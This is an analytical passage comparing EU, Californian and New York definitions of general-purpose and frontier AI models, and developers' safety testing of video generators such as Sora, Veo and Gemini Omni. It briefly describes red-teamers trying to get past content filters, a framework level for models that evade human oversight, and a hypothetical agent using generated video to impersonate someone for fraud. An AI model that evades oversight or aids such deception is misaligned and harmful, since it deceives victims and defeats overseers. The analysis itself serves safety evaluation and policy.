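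New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 did not require a model to be general-purpose. It covered any AI model that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train, along with some models distilled from those, so a weather model above both thresholds would have qualified. Amendments in 2026 replaced this definition with ones that closely follow California's.

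The table compares the thresholds. The last column gives the time 10,000 H100 processors, running at half their top speed, would need to reach each one. The Commission assumes that rate in one of its examples.

| Category | Compute above | Other main condition | Time on 10,000 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI model, EU | 10²³ FLOP (a guide) | Generates language, or images or video from text | 6 hours |
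| GPAI model with systemic risk, EU | 10²⁵ FLOP (a presumption) | As capable as the most advanced models | 23 days |
| Frontier model, California and New York | 10²⁶ operations (a requirement) | Is a foundation model | 234 days |

The American definitions differ from the European one in more than scale. The AI Act covers what a model can do competently, while California's SB 53 covers what people can adapt it to do. The same distinction separates a foundation model from a general-purpose one. GenCeption is a retrained video generator, so it is much better evidence of generality under Californian law than under European law.

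A large video generator would probably meet two of California's three conditions for a foundation model, because it is trained on a broad range of footage and researchers have adapted such models to many vision tasks. It is unclear whether it meets the third condition, that it be "designed for generality of output." It can show almost any scene, but a developer could reasonably argue that a model that outputs only video is not general in this sense.

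Compute is the bigger obstacle. According to the research group Epoch AI, the largest vision and language models used similar amounts of training compute before 2020, but the amount used for language models then grew much faster, and standalone vision models never caught up. The largest models have since become multimodal. Outsiders often can't check how much training compute a particular video model used, because developers publish too little and, as Epoch AI notes, image and video models have fewer standard benchmark scores from which to estimate it.

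A standalone video generator is therefore unlikely to be a frontier model today, though a developer with enough processors could train one. A generator is more likely to qualify if it is built from a large language model. If a company takes a language model trained with 10²⁶ operations and trains it further to generate video, SB 53 counts the original training too, so the resulting model exceeds the threshold. When applying its 10²⁵ threshold, the EU similarly counts the compute used to produce any existing weights that a developer builds into a new model. If the company instead connects the language model to a separate video generator, the language model's compute does not count toward the generator's total. Google has not specified in its documents which design Gemini Omni uses, so it is unclear how these rules apply to it.

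### Whether compute and output type are good proxies

The main argument for compute is practical. Developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, but can't test the model's abilities until later. Compute also reflects both model size and the amount of data, and even a small company can calculate it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that a threshold can identify models that may be more powerful and dangerous, which regulators can then examine more closely. On this view, compute only has to be good enough for that first selection.

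Critics can reply that neither compute nor output type measures generality, and the Commission itself calls compute "an imperfect proxy". All eight of its examples of specialised models are well above the compute threshold, and six also generate an output on the list, so without the exception those six would be wrongly classified as general-purpose. The Commission chose these examples to explain the exception, so they don't show how often the test fails in practice, but they do show that a narrow model can easily pass both parts.

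Compute is probably an even worse proxy for comparing models trained on different kinds of data. Much of a video model's training goes into getting light, texture and movement right, and 10²⁴ FLOP used for this may produce fewer distinct abilities than the same amount used for text. A fixed threshold also corresponds to greater capability over time, as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. European law can handle these problems better than Californian law because it allows exceptions below 10²³ FLOP and lets the Commission place models below 10²⁵ FLOP in the systemic-risk category. California's threshold has no exception for a smaller model that is just as capable.

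The harm from these errors depends on the duties involved. The basic GPAI duties are sensible for a large video generator even if it is task-specific, because other companies build products on it and its training data may include copyrighted films. Wrongly classifying one as general-purpose therefore does little harm beyond some paperwork. Errors at the higher thresholds are more serious because regulators may overlook a dangerous model, or a company may spend heavily on testing for abilities its model doesn't have.

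Compute and output format are therefore reasonable proxies for deciding who has to document a model, but GPAI status is weak evidence that the model is generally capable. A video generator can meet both criteria without anyone testing it on a second kind of task.

The Commission has looked for a better criterion than training compute. Its Joint Research Centre, which provides scientific advice, supplied evidence for the guidelines and set up a pool of experts to advise on which models count as GPAI. The draft guidelines described benchmarks as too immature to support a reliable rule, but the final version leaves open the possibility of using them later. A benchmark would measure what a model can do instead of how much compute was used to train it, but the Commission would have to choose the tasks, and the classification of video generators would depend heavily on that choice.

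## Which models developers test for dangerous capabilities

Within the limits set by law, companies decide which models to test for dangerous capabilities. Several have published safety frameworks explaining how they will determine whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, and what safeguards it would then need. Thorough testing can require outside experts and laboratory studies, so a framework needs a rule for choosing which models to test. Google DeepMind first considers how general and capable a model is, while OpenAI first considers the risk.

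### Google DeepMind's definition of a frontier model

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, applies to "frontier AI models". Its definition has five parts.

| Condition | Would a large video generator meet it? |
|---|---|
| Training on a large data set | Yes |
| Significant generality | Disputed |
| Ability to perform a wide range of distinctive tasks | Yes if one success in 12 attempts is enough, doubtful by a stricter standard |
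| High-impact capabilities | Unclear |
| Agentic and reasoning abilities near or above those of other Google models | Probably not |

Much of this wording matches the AI Act and California's SB 53. Like the AI Act's definition, Google's covers a model only if it can already perform the tasks, not if people would first have to adapt it.

The framework doesn't define "high-impact capabilities". In the AI Act, the phrase refers to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If Google means the same thing, the fourth condition adds little to the fifth.

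The fifth condition is the main one that excludes video generators. Agentic abilities are those a model needs to carry out long tasks by itself, such as running programs and reacting to the results. An ordinary video generator can't run a program, and even the best ones reason unreliably about visual puzzles. Their reasoning is also hard to compare with a language model's, because most reasoning tests require answers in text.

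This condition becomes harder to meet as Google's other models improve. A new video generator could reason as well as Google's best language model of two years ago and still not meet it. The condition makes sense if the aim is to find new dangers, since Google will already have assessed stronger models. But the stronger models' safeguards, such as refusing certain questions about pathogens, don't automatically carry over to the generator.

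If a model qualifies, Google assesses it before its first release outside the company, with a possible exception for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. The assessment compares the model with "critical capability levels", at which it could increase the risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. The levels cover four areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
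- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- AI research, where a model might speed up progress faster than society can manage it.

A lower level covers models that might evade human oversight.

Under its framework, Google DeepMind can also run a lighter check on a model that isn't on the frontier, to find out whether it needs the full assessment. This check considers the model's origin, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. A video generator could get a full assessment this way, but the check is optional and the framework doesn't specify what result would lead to a full assessment.

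### What developers have published about video models

Developers report safety findings in documents called system cards or model cards. The table compares OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) and *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), and Google DeepMind's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) and its card for Gemini Omni Flash (May 2026). A company may have run internal tests even where the table lists "No result given".

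| Model | Biological and similar weapons | Cyberattacks | Autonomy | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora | Set aside as beyond its scope | Set aside | Set aside | Possible risk, with safeguards |
| Veo 3 | Limited capability | Little evidence of risk | Little evidence of self-replication risk | Deepfakes worse than those from dedicated tools |
| Sora 2 | No result given | No result given | No result given | Filters caught 95.5% of banned political persuasion |
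| Gemini Omni Flash | No result given | No result given | No result given | Google restricted the editing of speech |

When OpenAI released the first Sora, its framework tracked persuasion as well as the three risks it set aside. OpenAI reasoned that those three risks are closely tied to models that interact with computer systems, have scientific knowledge or make decisions autonomously, all of which it considered beyond Sora "as a video-generation tool". OpenAI was classifying Sora here, not reporting a test result. Elsewhere in the same card, it calls Sora a foundation for models that can understand and simulate the real world. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a foundation may not yet have the abilities developers hope to build on it.

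OpenAI considered that Sora might help with impersonation, misinformation and social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access). It tried to block videos of well-known public figures and added watermarks and identifying data to Sora's output. It also tested a filter for deceptive election content on about 500 synthetic examples. The filter caught 98% of the deceptive examples, and 89% of the examples it flagged were deceptive.

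Google reports its findings on Veo 3 in two sentences, without scores or methods, so outsiders can't judge how hard the testers tried to bring out dangerous abilities. The findings still show that a developer can test a video generator for these risks and may think it worth doing. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1 Lite* (2026) refers readers to the Veo 3 card for its approach to safety evaluation, adding only that safety tests found no regression from Veo 3.1.

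In its launch announcement, OpenAI called Sora 2 a "general purpose video-audio generation system". The rest of the sentence is about background sound, speech and sound effects, so "general purpose" probably means that Sora 2 can make many kinds of footage and sound, rather than do many kinds of work. But OpenAI also described Sora 2 in the same announcement as significant progress towards "general-purpose world simulators".

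The tests in the Sora 2 card concern banned content. Outside testers tried to get around the safeguards and obtain sexual, violent, extremist and other banned videos. OpenAI also ran thousands of hostile prompts through a version of the model built to comply with them. Its filters caught between 95.1% of the resulting material, for violence and gore, and 99.7%, for self-harm. These figures measure how well the filters work, but not how convincing or harmful the footage would be without them. The card has no section on OpenAI's safety framework. The Sora product has been unavailable since 26 April 2026.

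The Gemini Omni Flash card describes automated tests, attempts by specialist teams to find weaknesses, and ethics and safety reviews before release. Google DeepMind says the model can change what people in a video say, and has restricted this ability while it works out how to offer it safely. The card links to a safety report that covers cyberattacks and other critical capabilities, but its results are for the language model Gemini 3 Pro, not for Omni Flash.

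Google may think Omni Flash doesn't meet its definition of a frontier model. Or it may treat Omni as a version of a Gemini model it has already assessed, because under its framework, versions count as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same training run. It may also have tested Omni without publishing the results, since the framework doesn't require Google to publish results for every model. The May card may also be out of date, since Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page shows an update to it on 27 August and a card for Omni 1.2 Flash dated 5 November.

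### The argument for exempting video models

OpenAI's reasoning about the first Sora could apply to any video generator. Designing a weapon, breaking into a network or escaping human control takes scientific knowledge, reasoning or the ability to act. Video generators don't have these to any significant degree, so testing them for such dangers would waste experts' time.

This argument is reasonable for a simple generator. A clip of a few seconds has little room for detailed instructions, and many models can't reliably write readable text. The argument is most convincing for AI self-improvement, because a model that can't write and run code can't do much AI research.

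A video generator that can do nothing else could still be used for dangerous manipulation. A person running a disinformation campaign can do all the planning, so the generator only has to produce footage that viewers believe.

Neither company's framework deals with this risk well. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion from its tracked risks because OpenAI decided it didn't meet the framework's criteria. The framework focuses on severe harm, meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds the decision unconvincing. He agrees that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society, but writes that this "does not get OpenAI off the hook". He notes that the previous framework's highest level described content that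 could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. A model that could do that would surely be capable of severe harm.

Harmful manipulation appears again in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements. But it applies only to the powerful models that Californian and European law single out, which probably excludes most standalone video generators. OpenAI also argues in the framework that monitoring after release is often a better response to manipulation than testing beforehand.

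That view is reasonable because no test of the model can show how people will label its clips. As OpenAI noted in the first Sora card, a generated scene of a protest can be legitimate fiction, but the same scene is disinformation if someone presents it as news. But monitoring begins only after release, and the company has much less control over a clip once a user has downloaded it and posted it elsewhere.

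Google DeepMind has a critical level for manipulation, which it calls exploratory. A model reaches it by substantially changing people's beliefs and behaviour "over the course of interactions with the model". This definition fits a chatbot much better than a video generator, because someone who sees a fake video on social media has never interacted with the model that made it. On a literal reading, a generator could help mislead millions of people without reaching the level.

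Developers could still test for this before release. Google's comparison of Veo 3's deepfakes with those from dedicated tools is a simple example. For a more direct test, developers could show people generated and real clips and then measure what the viewers believe.

### Generators with knowledge and reasoning

The best evidence against the exemption comes from image generators. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company asked the model for images, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert reviewed the results and found that a few were accurate enough that they might help. OpenAI therefore applied the safeguards it would use for a model with "High" biological capability, the level at which its framework requires strong protection before release. It excluded cyberattacks and self-improvement from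 the assessment because image models can't create and run code.

Five months later, OpenAI also tested the next version's ability to help with cyberattacks, leaving only self-improvement untested. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), the testers gave the image model biology and cybersecurity questions written for language models and told it to draw its working and final answer. They graded only the answer. Neither of the two models tested reached the High level in either area, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution. Testing for cyber risk was sensible because a model that can't run code might still explain an attack to someone who can.

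Images 2.0 has a thinking mode that can reason and search the web before it draws. OpenAI doesn't specify in the card which mode produced the worrying images, so the dangerous knowledge may have come from parts of the system other than the image generator. A hidden language model can make results misleading in research on what video models learn, but testers should usually leave it on in a safety test, because a malicious user would have its help too.

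The same method should work for video. Tong and colleagues got Sora 2 to write and speak answers to mathematics problems. The image results show that a developer can't rule out dangerous scientific knowledge in a model just because its output is visual, though they don't show that any video generator has such knowledge.

Video might also carry a risk that text and still images don't, because it can demonstrate movements that are hard to put into words. For now, generated videos contain too many physical errors to teach such movements reliably, and a novice would struggle to spot the mistakes.

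The exemption fits unified models even less well. Google advertises Gemini Omni as a model in which Gemini's "ability to reason meets the ability to create", and says its videos draw on Gemini's knowledge of the world. Google Cloud says version 1.1 provides text responses alongside the video. Advertising is weak evidence of how well a model reasons, but a company that promotes a video model for its reasoning and knowledge can't justify skipping safety tests by claiming that video models lack both.

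### Video models inside agents

A video generator might also be harmless alone but make an AI agent more dangerous. For example, an agent could use a language model to choose a fraud victim and write a script, then use a video generator to impersonate the victim's manager. Testing the two models separately could miss this danger, because neither can both plan the fraud and make the video.

OpenAI's framework nearly covers this case. One of its research categories is the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction, including social engineering where necessary. The framework also covers new agents that substantially advance what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's own staff use them. Google likewise adds other software to a model during its assessments to estimate what a system built around the model could do.

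Video models can also help agents plan, but so far this seems a smaller concern than deception, where a video generator would probably help an agent more. In the closed-loop tests by Zhang and colleagues, video models helped agents find and recognise things but barely improved the stronger robot policy's success rate at handling objects.

The developer of a video generator can't test it with every agent someone might build. The developer can test the combinations of generator and agent that it sells, and the developers of other agents are better placed to test their own.

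### Testing for particular risks

OpenAI's framework covers any new or updated release, whether or not the model is general, that has a "plausible chance" of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address. New frontier models and advanced agents are only examples.

For safety, a model's abilities are a better guide to which tests it needs than a label such as "general-purpose". A model trained only to design toxins would be too narrow for Google's definition but could still be extremely dangerous. A video generator could outline objects, solve mazes and simulate a robot's surroundings without adding much to the risk of a biological attack. Its developer should still test it for deception, for biological and cyber knowledge if it can write or speak its answers, and for self-improvement if it can write and run code.

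OpenAI's rule also has a weakness, because someone has to judge what is plausible before any testing. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. Outsiders may never learn its reasons, and the Sora 2 card doesn't explain whether the framework applied to that model.

Generality still helps with this judgement. The more kinds of work a model can do, the harder it is to predict which dangerous ones it can do, so a broad model should get the full set of tests even if nobody can name a likely danger. A narrow model may need only one or two tests. A first check can be simple, since OpenAI found the biological risk in Images 2.0 with a series of prompts and an expert's review.
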